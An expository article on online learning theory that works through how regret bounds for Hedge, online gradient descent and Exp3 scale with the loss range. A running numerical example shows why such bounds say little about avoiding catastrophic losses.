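# How regret bounds depend on the loss range, and what they can say about catastrophic losses

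## Regret and the assumption of bounded losses

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies algorithms which repeatedly make a decision and observe the resulting loss, with no separate training phase. Such an algorithm might choose routes on a network or banners for a web page. Theorists assume very little about where the data come from, and in a hostile enough environment every course of action leads to high losses, so they cannot guarantee a low loss in absolute terms. They instead study the algorithm's regret, which is how much more it loses than the best single course of action would have lost over the same period. A regret bound is a theorem that puts an upper limit on the regret.

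Most of these theorems assume that no single loss exceeds a known ceiling. Their bounds grow in proportion to that ceiling, so the assumption matters much more when one mistake could wreck the whole system than when it only wastes a banner ad.

In the textbook *Online Learning*, Orabona (2019) traces the idea of regret to a 1951 article by the statistician Savage, who compared the result of an action with the result of the best action in the same state of the world. Savage thought the word "regret" was too charged with emotion. In 1957 Hannan applied the idea to repeated games, with a randomized strategy whose expected average regret tends to zero.

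### The repeated game

*A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) begins with a gambler who keeps losing at the races. He lets his friends bet for him and divides each race's stake among them according to how well they have been doing. He hopes to end the season with nearly as much money as if he had placed every bet with the luckiest friend.

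In general terms, a learner has $N$ options and plays $T$ rounds, where $T$ is the horizon. In round $t$ it gives each option $i$ a weight $p_{t,i}$; the weights are non-negative and add up to one. The environment then reveals a loss $\ell_{t,i}$ for every option, and the learner suffers the weighted average of these losses. One can also read the weights as probabilities. The learner then draws a single option at random, and the weighted average is its expected loss. After $T$ rounds the regret is

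$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_{t,i}\,\ell_{t,i}\;-\;\min_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{t,i}.$$

The double sum is the learner's total expected loss. The minimum is the total loss of the comparator, the fixed option used as the learner's benchmark. Here, the comparator is the option with the smallest total loss over the whole sequence. Nobody can identify it before the game ends, and a bound can hold even if the learner never does. If the learner's total after 100 rounds is 36 and the best option's total is 30, the regret is 6 and the average regret, $R_T/T$, is 0.06. Regret is sublinear when average regret tends to zero as the horizon grows. Researchers call an algorithm with sublinear regret "no-regret", although its total regret may keep growing forever.

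The bounds hold for every loss sequence that stays within the ceiling, including one designed to defeat the learner. Whatever produces the losses is therefore called the "adversary", although, as *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) points out, it need not be malicious and might simply draw losses from a distribution. Freund and Schapire let the adversary see the learner's weights before it sets the losses, but it must not foresee which option the learner will draw at random. Orabona shows why with two options. If the adversary can predict the learner's choice, it can assign a loss of 1 to that option and 0 to the other in every round. Over $T$ rounds, the learner loses $T$. The two options' losses also add up to $T$, so the better option loses at most $T/2$, and the regret is at least $T/2$ whatever the learner does.

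Feedback comes in two main forms. Under full information, the learner sees the losses of all the options after each round, as in the racing story. Under bandit feedback, it sees only the loss of the option it chose, like a gambler who learns nothing about the slot machines he did not play. Cesa-Bianchi and Shamir (2017), in *Bandit Regret Scaling with the Effective Loss Range*, define both for an oblivious adversary, which fixes all the losses before the first round. Orabona makes the same restriction for bandits, partly because regret is hard to interpret without it. If the losses depend on the learner's earlier choices, regret evaluates the comparator on a sequence of losses that might not have occurred if the comparator had been playing.

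Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that in the standard model the agent's actions have no permanent effect on the environment. A catastrophe is a very large loss in one round, and the next round begins as if nothing had happened. The number a designer assigns to that loss therefore has to account for all the damage, including everything the catastrophe would have made impossible afterwards.

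### What rescaling to the unit interval hides

The argument from here on uses one numerical example, a game with $N = 10$ options and $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ rounds. Ordinary losses lie between 0 and 1, and a catastrophe is a loss of $M = 1{,}000{,}000$. The loss range, meaning the difference between the smallest and largest possible losses in a round, is therefore also $M$. The designer is willing to accept an average regret of up to $\varepsilon$ per round. Here $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which is a hundredth of the worst ordinary loss.

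Textbook theorems seldom mention an $M$. Freund and Schapire assume that every loss has a bound and then, "without loss of generality", place all losses in the interval $[0,1]$. Cesa-Bianchi and Shamir do the same with the abbreviation "w.l.o.g." As mathematics this is sound. Suppose the losses lie between $a$ and $a+M$, and define $\ell'_{t,i} = (\ell_{t,i}-a)/M$, which lies between 0 and 1. Because the weights add up to one, the learner's loss in round $t$ is

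$$\sum_i p_{t,i}\,\ell_{t,i}=a+M\sum_i p_{t,i}\,\ell'_{t,i}.$$

The comparator's loss is likewise $a + M\ell'_{t,i}$. Subtracting it from the learner's loss cancels $a$ but leaves the factor $M$, so $R_T = M R'_T$, where $R'_T$ is the regret on the rescaled losses. A regret bound for losses in $[0,1]$ therefore extends to losses in any finite range when multiplied by $M$.

The price is easy to forget, because it does not appear in the theorem as printed. An average regret of 0.01 reads like one per cent of something small. In the original units it is $0.01M$:

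| Quantity | Original units | After division by $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst ordinary loss | 1 | 0.000001 |
| One catastrophe | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Average regret of 0.01 on the unit scale | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| The same regret summed over $T$ rounds | 10,000,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Tolerance $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | 0.01 | 0.00000001 |

So a bound of 0.01 on the unit scale allows 10,000 catastrophes in a million rounds. It is also too loose to be useful for ordinary performance. An option that suffers the worst ordinary loss in every round has a total loss of 1,000,000, the same as one catastrophe, and the bound allows ten thousand times that much. To meet the tolerance, the designer would need an average regret of one hundred-millionth on the unit scale.

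Orabona objects to the common practice of setting such constants to 1, because it hides the units. His example concerns the learning rate, the number that controls how strongly an algorithm reacts to each loss. If an algorithm's decisions are positions in metres, and we switch to kilometres without changing the learning rate, the effective learning rate becomes a million times larger. The algorithm then follows a different path, even though the problem is the same. Losses have units too, so a formula without $M$ is either valid only for $M = 1$ or incomplete.

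Dividing by $M$ also requires knowing $M$. De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013) make this complaint about normalized losses in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, and present AdaHedge, an algorithm that does not need the range in advance. AdaHedge chooses the same weights if all the losses are multiplied by a constant. Moulin, Esposito and van der Hoeven (2025), in *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate*, list several other algorithms that adapt to an unknown range. This helps with catastrophes, since the worst loss is often one that nobody has yet seen. But the guarantee still depends on $M$. De Rooij and colleagues note that a sensible bound must grow by the same factor as the losses, because the regret does. Moulin and colleagues summarize the regret of standard algorithms as order $M\sqrt{T\log N}$, and an algorithm that adapts to the range does not reduce $M$, although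 the designer no longer has to guess it.

### Loss range and effective loss range

The constant $a$ dropped out of the calculation above, and it would have dropped out even if it had changed from round to round, because adding the same amount to all ten losses in a round leaves the regret unchanged. According to *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice*, most known bounds lack this stability and change when the losses are shifted, even though the regret does not. The paper treats stable bounds as more fundamental, and de Rooij and colleagues adopt the same standard.

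Adding the same amount to every option's loss in a round does not change regret, so only the differences between options matter. Cesa-Bianchi and Shamir call the largest difference in any single round the effective loss range. It can be far smaller than the full loss range. With full information, some algorithms have regret that grows with the effective range rather than the full range. Bandit feedback generally rules this out unless the learner knows something more about the losses. Regret usually cannot grow more slowly than in proportion to the effective range. *Adaptation to Easy Data in Prediction with Limited Advice* (2018) contains a proof that worst-case regret must grow linearly with the effective range when the learner sees two losses per round.

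Whether a catastrophe counts towards regret therefore depends on which other options it affects. Suppose the ten options are routes through a network, and one day the whole network fails, so that every route loses $M$. The learner and the comparator both lose a million, so the round adds nothing to the regret. The loss range is a million, but the effective range may still be 1 or less. If this happened in every round, the total loss would be $10^{12}$, and a learner with zero regret would still have fully met its guarantee.

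Suppose only the route the learner has chosen fails, while the comparator's route has zero loss that day. The round adds the full $M$ to the regret, and the effective range is as large as the loss range. If the learner had spread its weight evenly over the ten routes and one of them failed, the expected addition would be $M/10$, or 100,000. That is still more than the worst ordinary option could lose in 99,999 rounds.

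Even when catastrophes are selective, a learner can have many of them and no regret. Suppose ten routes fail one per round in a repeating order, and all other losses are zero. Each route then fails 100,000 times in a million rounds. A learner with equal weights has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe in every round, so its expected total is also 100,000 and its regret is exactly zero. Someone who noticed the pattern could have avoided every failure by switching routes, but regret as defined here compares the learner only with fixed options.

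A learner with low regret can therefore still have high loss, because low regret means only that it did about as well as the comparator, which may have done terribly. Plaut and colleagues also object that, even when the comparator is perfectly safe, sublinear regret allows any number of mistakes, however large the losses, provided that the average regret goes to zero. Fixing $M$ limits the loss from each mistake, but the total regret allowed can still grow without limit as the horizon lengthens, even while the average falls. They therefore ask for subconstant regret, where the total itself tends to zero.

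### Loose bounds and vacuous bounds

In each round the learner can lose at most $M$ more than the comparator, so regret over $T$ rounds never exceeds $MT$, even for a learner that ignores all feedback. A regret bound is vacuous if it is no tighter than this. For example, when losses are scaled so that $M = 1$, a theorem that guarantees only that average regret is at most 1 is vacuous.

A loose bound is higher than the learner's worst-case regret but lower than the trivial bound $MT$. Suppose an algorithm's regret on the most damaging sequence is $300M$, and a theorem bounds it by $500M$. The theorem is loose, and a better proof might close the gap. It is still far from vacuous as a statement about regret, since $MT$ is $1{,}000{,}000M$ in the running example.

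If the comparator never causes a catastrophe and we ignore ordinary losses, a regret limit of $500M allows the learner 500 expected catastrophes, or one in every 2,000 rounds. An insurer can use this limit to price the average claim, but an engineer can't use it to determine whether there will be a catastrophe at all. By Markov's inequality, the probability of at least one catastrophe is no larger than the expected number of catastrophes. An expected number of 0.02 would therefore limit that probability to 2 per cent, but an expected number of 500 gives no useful limit because no probability exceeds 1.

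A bound is therefore vacuous for catastrophes if it allows the expected number of catastrophes to be one or more. A sharper proof does not necessarily help. If someone tightened the imaginary theorem's bound from 500 to the true worst case of 300, the engineer would know no more than before.

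## How the loss range enters the bounds for Hedge and online gradient descent

Hedge, the algorithm that Freund and Schapire wrote for their gambler's problem, has a proven bound of about $1{,}073M$ in the running example. The earlier limit of $500M$ came from an imaginary theorem. The proof of Hedge's bound is short, and $M$ enters it in only one line.

Every such proof needs an upper limit on the losses. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) explains that without one, the adversary could keep shrinking the scale of the losses from round to round, and the learner would never recover from a bad first round. A game with a catastrophic loss in the first round and ordinary losses afterward is close to this case, because each ordinary round can reduce the regret by at most 1.

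### The Hedge bound, line by line

Hedge keeps a positive number $w_{t,i}$ for every option, its raw weight. All raw weights start at 1, and after each round the algorithm shrinks them according to the losses:

$$w_{t+1,i}=w_{t,i}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{t,i}}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. Hedge divides each raw weight by the sum of all the raw weights, $W_t$, to get the weights $p_{t,i}$ that it plays. The proof tracks $W_t$ from the first round to the last and bounds it above and below.

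The lower estimate needs only the best option, whose total loss we can call $L^*$. Its raw weight after the last round is $e^{-\eta L^*}$, and a sum of positive numbers cannot be smaller than one of them. At the start the sum is $N$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{W_{T+1}}{W_1}\;\ge\;-\eta L^*-\ln N.$$

The upper estimate goes round by round. From the update rule,

$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}=\sum_i p_{t,i}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{t,i}}.$$

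The right-hand side is the average of $e^{-\eta X}$, where $X$ is the loss of an option drawn with the learner's own probabilities. If the exponential function were a straight line, the logarithm of this average would simply be $-\eta$ times the learner's expected loss. Because the function is curved there is an error, and Hoeffding's lemma limits it. For a random variable $X$ that stays within an interval of length $M$, and for any number $s$,

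$$\ln \mathbb{E}\,e^{sX}\;\le\;s\,\mathbb{E}X+\frac{s^2M^2}{8}.$$

The factor of 1/8 comes from bounding the second derivative of the left-hand side as a function of $s$. At $s=0$ the function equals 0 and has slope $\mathbb{E}X$. Its second derivative at any $s$ is the variance of $X$ under a reweighted distribution on the same interval. A distribution on an interval of length $M$ has variance at most $M^2/4$, which is the variance of a fair coin toss between the two endpoints. Integrating this bound twice gives the term $s^2M^2/8$.

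With $s=-\eta$, and with $\hat\ell_t$ for the learner's expected loss in round $t$, the lemma gives

$$\ln\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}\;\le\;-\eta\,\hat\ell_t+\frac{\eta^2M^2}{8}.$$

This is the line where $M$ enters. Nothing before it depends on the loss range, and the remaining steps are bookkeeping. Adding up the $T$ rounds, comparing the total with the lower estimate and dividing by $\eta$ produces

$$R_T\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta M^2T}{8}.$$

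The first term is the cost of learning slowly. With a small $\eta$, Hedge takes a long time to move its weight away from bad options. The second is the cost of overreacting to losses that may say nothing about the next round. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal:

$$\eta=\frac{1}{M}\sqrt{\frac{8\ln N}{T}},\qquad R_T\;\le\;M\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

The bound before tuning contains $M^2$, but the tuned learning rate contains $1/M$, which cancels one factor of $M$. Orabona's argument about units also implies this scaling, because an exponential makes sense only for a unitless quantity, so $\eta$ must be measured in the inverse unit of the losses.

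Orabona takes losses between $-L_\infty$ and $L_\infty$ and gets $L_\infty\sqrt{2T\ln N}$, which is the same bound, since the range is then $2L_\infty$. Other proofs give different constants. Hazan uses the simpler inequality $e^{-x}\le 1-x+x^2$ in place of Hoeffding's lemma, so his second term contains the squared losses themselves. For losses between 0 and $M$, the best learning rate then gives $2M\sqrt{T\ln N}$, or about $3{,}035M$ in the running example. Freund and Schapire's bound for losses in $[0,1]$ is $\sqrt{2T\ln N}+\ln N$, which comes to about $2{,}148M$ when scaled to losses between 0 and $M$, though it can be much smaller if the designer knows in advance that the best option will lose little. Hazan leaves the case of payoffs up to some number $G$ as an exercise and writes the regret as $c\sqrt{T\log N}$, where $c$ is independent of $T$ and $N$ but includes the dependence on $G$.

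Hoeffding's lemma requires only that the losses in a single round fit into an interval of length $M$, and the interval can move between rounds. So the $M$ in Hedge's bound can be the effective loss range. In *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge*, Freund, Harvey and colleagues (2026) cap the difference between any two options' losses in a round at a constant $B$ but don't cap the losses themselves.

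If one of the ten options can cause a catastrophe, though, the bound uses that option's range for all ten. Orabona points out that the bound for exponential weights scales with the largest range among the options, and he describes another algorithm for designers who know each option's range beforehand.

### What the tuned learning rate does to the weights

Orabona says the regret bound is "the only guideline we have" for choosing the learning rate. In the running example, it gives $\eta\approx 4.3\times10^{-9}$. At that rate, a catastrophe multiplies an option's raw weight by $e^{-0.0043}$, a reduction of about 0.4 per cent. It takes about 160 catastrophes to halve the raw weight.

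Ordinary losses barely change the weights. An option that does worse than another by a full 1 in every round falls behind by a million over the game's million rounds. That equals the loss from one catastrophe, so the option's weight is again only 0.4 per cent lower.

If the designer had tuned Hedge for ordinary losses alone, with $M=1$, the formula would have given $\eta\approx0.0043$, a million times the earlier rate. An ordinary gap of 1 would then have the effect that a catastrophe had before, and a catastrophe would multiply the raw weight by $e^{-4292}$, removing the option at once. The table compares the two learning rates on three loss sequences over a million rounds.

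| | Tuned for $M=1{,}000{,}000$ | Tuned for $M=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weight left after one catastrophe | 99.57% | practically 0 |
| Nine options fail in every round, the tenth never: regret in catastrophes | 537 | 0.9 |
| The ten options fail in turn, one per round: regret in catastrophes | 193 | 192,897 |
| No catastrophes; nine options lose 1 in every round, the tenth 0: regret in ordinary units | 899,800 | 537 |

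In the first sequence, one round is enough to show which option to choose. The cautious learner still goes through 537 expected catastrophes before it has moved its weight there. This number is $\ln N/\eta$ divided by $M$, and $\ln N/\eta$ is half of the bound. With the learning rate that the theorem recommends, this algorithm therefore reaches half of the $1{,}073M$ on a very easy problem, so the bound's size is not merely an artefact of a loose proof.

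The second sequence, the repeating order of failures described earlier, shows why the theorem leads to such caution anyway. Past failures give no useful information here about which fixed option is best. The fast learner drops each option as soon as it fails and shifts its weight to those that have not failed yet, which are exactly the ones about to fail. In each cycle of ten rounds its expected number of catastrophes is $\tfrac{1}{10}+\tfrac19+\dots+1\approx2.93$, compared with 1 for any fixed option. The cautious learner barely changes its weights and does almost as well as a fixed option. A guarantee for all sequences has to cover this one, and for the fast learner the formula $\ln N/\eta+\eta M^2T/8$ gives more than 500 times the trivial limit $MT$.

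The third sequence contains no catastrophe, but the cautious learner still loses about 0.9 more per round than the best option, only because a catastrophe was possible. This is ninety times the tolerance of 0.01. An algorithm such as AdaHedge, which sets its learning rate from the losses it has seen, avoids this extra loss until the first catastrophe occurs.

### Gradient descent and the slope of the loss

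Many decisions involve choosing from a continuous range rather than a list, such as setting a machine's speed on a dial from 0 to 1. In each round, the learner chooses a point $x_t$ in a set of diameter $D$, the largest distance between two of its points. The learner then incurs the loss $f_t(x_t)$, where $f_t$ is a new loss function picked by the adversary for that round. Theorists assume that the set and the functions are convex. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the line segment between any two points on the graph.

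In 2003 Zinkevich proposed to move the point a little downhill after every round, an algorithm that he called greedy projection and that most authors now call online gradient descent. The learner computes the gradient $g_t$ of the latest loss function at $x_t$, which on a dial is just the slope, and sets

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi(x_t-\eta g_t).$$

The operation $\Pi$ replaces a point outside the set with the nearest point inside it. The next loss function may be entirely different, so a step downhill on the last one does not by itself guarantee anything about the next round. The bound comes from tracking the distance between $x_t$ and the comparator $u$, which is now a point in the set.

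A convex function lies above each of its tangent lines, so

$$f_t(x_t)-f_t(u)\;\le\;g_t\cdot(x_t-u).$$

Projecting onto a convex set never takes a point further from anything inside the set. Therefore

$$\|x_{t+1}-u\|^2\;\le\;\|x_t-\eta g_t-u\|^2=\|x_t-u\|^2-2\eta\,g_t\cdot(x_t-u)+\eta^2\|g_t\|^2.$$

Solving for the middle term and inserting it in the first inequality gives

$$f_t(x_t)-f_t(u)\;\le\;\frac{\|x_t-u\|^2-\|x_{t+1}-u\|^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta\|g_t\|^2}{2}.$$

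When we add up the rounds, each distance cancels against the one in the next round, and only the first and last remain. The first squared distance is at most $D^2$, and we can drop the last because it has a minus sign. If no slope exceeds $G$, the result is

$$R_T\;\le\;\frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta G^2T}{2}.$$

The best step size is $\eta=D/(G\sqrt T)$, which gives $R_T\le DG\sqrt T$. This has the same form as the Hedge bound, with $G$ in place of $M$. Before tuning, the term that grows with $\eta$ again contains the square of the loss scale, and tuning removes one of the two factors. According to Orabona, the term that grows with $\eta$ would not be there if the learner could see each loss function before choosing its point.

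The tuning matters a good deal. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) restates Zinkevich's original theorem for the step size $1/\sqrt t$, which requires no knowledge of $D$ or $G$. The bound is then

$$\frac{D^2\sqrt T}{2}+\Big(\sqrt T-\frac12\Big)G^2.$$

The slope $G$ stays squared in this bound because nothing in the step size offsets it. Squaring makes no difference when $G=1$, but with $D=1$ and $G=1{,}000{,}000$, the bound is about $10^{15}$, a thousand times more than the learner could lose if it suffered a catastrophe in every round. Hazan uses the step size $D/(G\sqrt t)$, which does not require knowing the horizon, and obtains a bound of $\tfrac32DG\sqrt T$. He also proves that no algorithm can improve on $DG\sqrt T$ in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

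### Why a narrow cliff costs more than its height

Unlike Hedge's bound, which depends on the loss range $M$, the gradient descent bound $DG\sqrt T$ depends on the maximum slope $G$ of the loss and the diameter $D$ of the set. A loss with slope at most $G$ can change by at most $GD$ across the set. So $M\le GD$, which means the gradient descent bound is at least $M\sqrt T$ and can be much larger.

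Take the dial again, with $D=1$. Running the machine slowly wastes time, at an ordinary cost of $1-x$ per round. Up to 0.9 the machine is safe. Beyond that point the probability of a breakdown rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, and a breakdown costs $M$. The expected breakdown cost therefore climbs from 0 at 0.9 to $M$ at 1, with slope $10M$. The ordinary slope of 1 is negligible beside it, and the bound is

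$$DG\sqrt T=1\times10M\times1{,}000=10{,}000M.$$

If the same rise from 0 to $M$ were spread over the whole dial, the slope would be $M$ and the bound $1{,}000M$. The catastrophic loss is $M$ in both cases, but the bound is ten times larger for the cliff. For a cliff of width $b$, the bound is $M\sqrt T/b$. It reaches $MT$, the largest possible regret, when the width is $1/\sqrt T$, here a thousandth of the dial. For any narrower cliff, the bound is vacuous even for regret.

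The tuned step size is $\eta=D/(G\sqrt T)=10^{-10}$. A gradient of the maximum size $G$ moves the dial by $\eta G=D/\sqrt T=0.001$, regardless of $M$. A round with the ordinary slope of 1 moves it by $10^{-10}$.

If the operator starts the dial at 0, a million rounds of ordinary feedback raise it only to 0.0001. The dial never comes near the cliff, but the total regret is almost 900,000 because the best setting was 0.9. If the operator starts the dial at 1, the learner has the right direction from the first round, but its step size lowers the dial by only 0.001 per round, so the dial takes 100 rounds to leave the cliff. The probability of a breakdown is 1 in the first of those rounds, 0.99 in the second, and so on, which adds up to 50.5 expected breakdowns.

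As with Hedge, choosing the step size for ordinary losses alone causes the opposite problem. With $G=1$ the formula gives $\eta=0.001$, and the dial moves from 0 to the cliff in 900 rounds. It then goes 0.001 past it, where the probability of a breakdown is 1 per cent. The slope there is ten million, so the next step would move the dial left by 10,000 times its own width, and the projection returns it to 0. Over a million rounds the dial repeats this cycle about 1,100 times, causing about 11 expected breakdowns.

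That is far fewer than 50.5, but a cautious start at 0 would have had none, so neither step size is better on every problem. The bound of $10{,}000M$ is well above all of these totals because it must hold even when an adversary changes the loss function from round to round, and this machine never changes.

The cliff has a corner at 0.9, where its slope is undefined. Orabona shows that the proof still works if the algorithm uses a subgradient there, which is the slope of any line that touches the graph at the corner and never goes above it. The proof does require the loss to be convex.

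### Catastrophes shaped like a step

In a real catastrophe, the loss often jumps at a threshold, with no slope leading up to it. A bridge, for example, holds up to a certain load and collapses above it. On the dial, such a loss would be 0 up to 0.9 and $M$ above that.

This function is not convex. It is 0 at 0.85 and $M$ at 1, so a convex function with those values would be at most $M/2$ at the midpoint, 0.925, but this one is already $M$ there. In practice, gradient descent fails because the function is flat on both sides of the jump. At 0.95 the slope is 0, so gradient descent would stay there and cause a catastrophe every round. If we add the ordinary loss $1-x$, the slope on both sides of the jump becomes $-1$, which moves gradient descent further towards 1.

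The designer can give the algorithm a convex function instead, but the bound then applies to that substitute. The cliff from the machine example is one candidate, but if a breakdown is certain anywhere above 0.9, it understates the loss just above that point. At 0.901 the substitute loss is $0.01M$, while the true loss is $M$. A learner could have a hundred catastrophes there while its recorded loss rose by only $M$, so limiting regret on the substitute would do little to limit the number of catastrophes.

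To be safe, the substitute must never be less than the true loss. It could start rising at 0.8, reach $M$ at 0.9 and continue to $2M$ at 1. Every catastrophe then adds at least $M$ to the recorded loss. But the substitute also adds loss for settings between 0.8 and 0.9, which are safe, so the comparator becomes a setting of about 0.8, with an ordinary loss of 0.2 per round instead of the 0.1 that was possible. Over a million rounds this adds 100,000, a tenth of the loss from one catastrophe.

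The slope is again $10M$ and the bound is again $10{,}000M$. A designer who starts the slope at 0.4 cuts the bound by a factor of five, to $2{,}000M$, but gives up 500,000 in ordinary performance compared with the setting of 0.9. The wide margin appears worth that loss in performance, but a bound of $2{,}000M$ still allows 2,000 catastrophes.

A designer who knows where the edge is can get a much lower bound by shortening the dial to $[0,0.9]$. This is equivalent to adding to the loss what Orabona describes as the indicator function of a set, which is 0 inside the set and infinite outside, and is convex whenever the set is. The projection then keeps the learner on the safe side in every round, so the largest slope is the ordinary 1 and the bound falls to 900 in ordinary units. The infinite penalty doesn't affect the bound because the learner never incurs it. This method requires someone to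 have located the edge before the first round.

Hedge also avoids the problem, because it does not need the loss to be convex in $x$. Suppose the operator allows only ten settings, $0.1, 0.2,\dots,1$, and the learner chooses a probability for each. Its expected loss is a weighted average of ten numbers, which is a linear and therefore convex function of those probabilities. Orabona describes randomization in general as a way of making such a problem convex. The bound no longer depends on the steepness of the jump, and it is $1{,}073M$, lower than for the convex cliff. A finer grid of 1,000 settings raises it only to about $1{,}858M$, because the bound depends on the number of options only through its logarithm.

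Gradient descent could also adjust the ten probabilities directly. The set of these probabilities has diameter $\sqrt2$, and ten losses of up to $M$ make a gradient of length up to $\sqrt{10}\,M$, so the general formula gives a bound of $4{,}472M$. This bound grows with $\sqrt N$, which is why Hedge is the usual choice when the options form a list. The learner can then tolerate jumps, but it must give every setting some probability, including settings it has already seen fail.

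### Strongly convex losses

For some convex losses the bound grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. These are strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at every point by at least some amount $\mu>0$. Formally, for all points $x$ and $u$ in the set, with $g$ the gradient at $x$,

$$f(u)\;\ge\;f(x)+g\cdot(u-x)+\frac{\mu}{2}\|u-x\|^2.$$

The last term improves the proof. It subtracts $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|x_t-u\|^2$ from the learner's regret in every round, so a learner that is far from the comparator gets a larger discount. With a shrinking step size $\eta_t=1/(\mu t)$, these discounts exactly cancel all the distance terms, and only the gradient terms remain:

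$$R_T\;\le\;\frac12\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_tG^2=\frac{G^2}{2\mu}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac1t\;\le\;\frac{G^2}{2\mu}(1+\ln T).$$

In Orabona's example, the learner guesses a number between 0 and 1, and its loss is the squared distance to the adversary's number. Here $\mu=2$ and $G=2$, so the regret over a million rounds is at most $1+\ln T$, about 14.8. The general bound $DG\sqrt T$ is 2,000.

The bound contains $G^2$, and there is no free step size to tune that might remove the square. The effect of the square depends on which quantities the designer raises. If every loss in the guessing game is multiplied by a million ($M$), the slope and the curvature both become $2M$. The ratio $G^2/\mu$ then grows by a factor of $M$, and the bound becomes $14.8M$. This scaling is linear, as it must be for any regret bound when the units change.

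A catastrophe does not change the units. It makes one part of the loss function enormous and leaves the rest alone. If we add the cliff between 0.9 and 1 to the ordinary guessing game, the slope jumps to about $10M$, but the cliff is a straight line and contributes no curvature, so $\mu$ is still 2. The bound becomes

$$\frac{(10M)^2}{2\times2}\times14.8\approx3.7\times10^{14},$$

which is 370 times the trivial limit $MT=10^{12}$. Doubling the cost of the catastrophe would make it four times as large.

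A more strongly curved cliff would not help, because the loss must have curvature at least $\mu$ over the whole dial, including $[0,0.9]$, where losses are ordinary. At the midpoint of that interval, such a function lies at least $\mu\times0.9^2/8$ below the average of its values at the two ends. If all losses there are between 0 and 1, this gap cannot exceed 1, so $\mu$ cannot exceed about 9.9. Even with $\mu=9.9$, the bound would still be about 75 times the trivial limit.

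The algorithm's behaviour fits these numbers. In round one million the step size is $1/(2\times10^6)$, and a slope of $10M$ would still move the dial by 5, five times its width. Whenever the learner touches the cliff during the game, the update therefore sends it back to 0. Orabona warns that the logarithmic bound beats the general one only when $T$ is large enough, which takes about $9\times10^{15}$ rounds in the guessing game with the cliff. Until then, ignoring the curvature and using the constant step size gives the designer a better guarantee, with a bound of $10{,}000M$.

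## How the loss range enters bandit bounds

Under bandit feedback, where the learner sees only the loss of the option it chose, the proven bound in the running example rises from Hedge's $1{,}073M$ to about $12{,}580M$.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) proved this bound for Exp3 ("exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation") in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. Exp3 is a variant of Hedge that replaces unobserved losses with estimates.

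### Exp3 and the cost of estimating losses

After each round, Exp3 divides the loss of the chosen option by the probability with which it chose that option. The estimates for all other options are zero:

$$\hat\ell_{t,i}=\begin{cases}\ell_{t,i}/p_{t,i}&\text{if the learner chose }i,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

It then updates the weights as Hedge does, using these estimates in place of the losses. Dividing by the probability makes up for the rounds in which an option's loss isn't observed. An option with probability 0.01 is chosen about once in a hundred rounds, so its loss is multiplied by 100 when it is observed. The estimate is correct on average, because $p\cdot\ell/p+(1-p)\cdot0=\ell$.

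The importance-weighted estimate of an option's loss is correct on average but can be far off in any single round. Suppose the algorithm chooses an option with probability $p = 0.01$, and that option causes a catastrophic loss $M$ every time. Its estimated loss is then $M/p = 100M$ in about one per cent of rounds and 0 in the rest. For a loss $\ell$, the variance of the estimate is $\ell^2(1/p-1)$, which is close to $M^2/p$ when $\ell = M$ and $p$ is small.

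This variance enters the bound through the same step of the Hedge proof that brought in $M$. Hoeffding's lemma is no longer useful there, because the estimates can be many times larger than $M$. The inequality $e^{-x}\le1-x+x^2/2$, valid for $x\ge0$, takes its place and leaves a term with the squared estimates, weighted by the learner's probabilities. Its expected value in one round is

$$\sum_i p_{t,i}\cdot p_{t,i}\Big(\frac{\ell_{t,i}}{p_{t,i}}\Big)^2=\sum_i\ell_{t,i}^2\;\le\;NM^2.$$

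With full information the corresponding sum is $\sum_i p_{t,i}\ell_{t,i}^2$, which is at most $M^2$. Bandit feedback therefore multiplies this term by $N$, and the bound becomes

$$R_T\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta NM^2T}{2},\qquad\text{or}\qquad R_T\;\le\;M\sqrt{2TN\ln N}$$

with the best learning rate. In the running example this is $6{,}786M$. The same inequality with full information gives $2{,}146M$, so the price of seeing one loss instead of ten is a factor of $\sqrt{10}$.

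Auer and colleagues work with rewards instead of losses, and their constant is larger. For rewards in $[0,1]$ they prove a bound of $2\sqrt{e-1}\sqrt{TN\ln N}$, and for any other range they multiply it by the length of the range. A loss is a negative reward, so the bound for losses between 0 and $M$ is

$$2\sqrt{e-1}\;M\sqrt{TN\ln N}\;\approx\;2.62\,M\sqrt{TN\ln N},$$

which is the $12{,}580M$ from the beginning.

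In both versions the bound is proportional to $M$, as it was for Hedge. The number of options matters much more than it did for Hedge. With 1,000 settings of the dial, Hedge's bound is $1{,}858M$, while Exp3's is about $218{,}000M$, more than a fifth of the trivial limit $MT$.

The original Exp3 also chooses every option with probability at least $\gamma/N$ in each round, where the designer sets $\gamma$ in advance. Without this minimum, the algorithm might stop choosing an option after a bad start and miss any later improvement. The recommended $\gamma$ in the running example is about 0.0037, so the algorithm chooses each option at least 366 times in expectation over a million rounds. If nine options fail in every round, this minimum alone leads to about 3,300 expected catastrophes, most of them long after the algorithm has tried all nine options and each has failed.

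All these figures are expected values, and a single run can turn out much worse. Auer and colleagues estimate that the regret of Exp3 could reach the order of $T^{3/4}$, or about $31{,}600M$ in the running example, because its estimates have such high variance. Their modified algorithm, Exp3.P, controls this variance and has a bound that holds with high probability. For a probability of 99 per cent, the bound is about $82{,}500M$.

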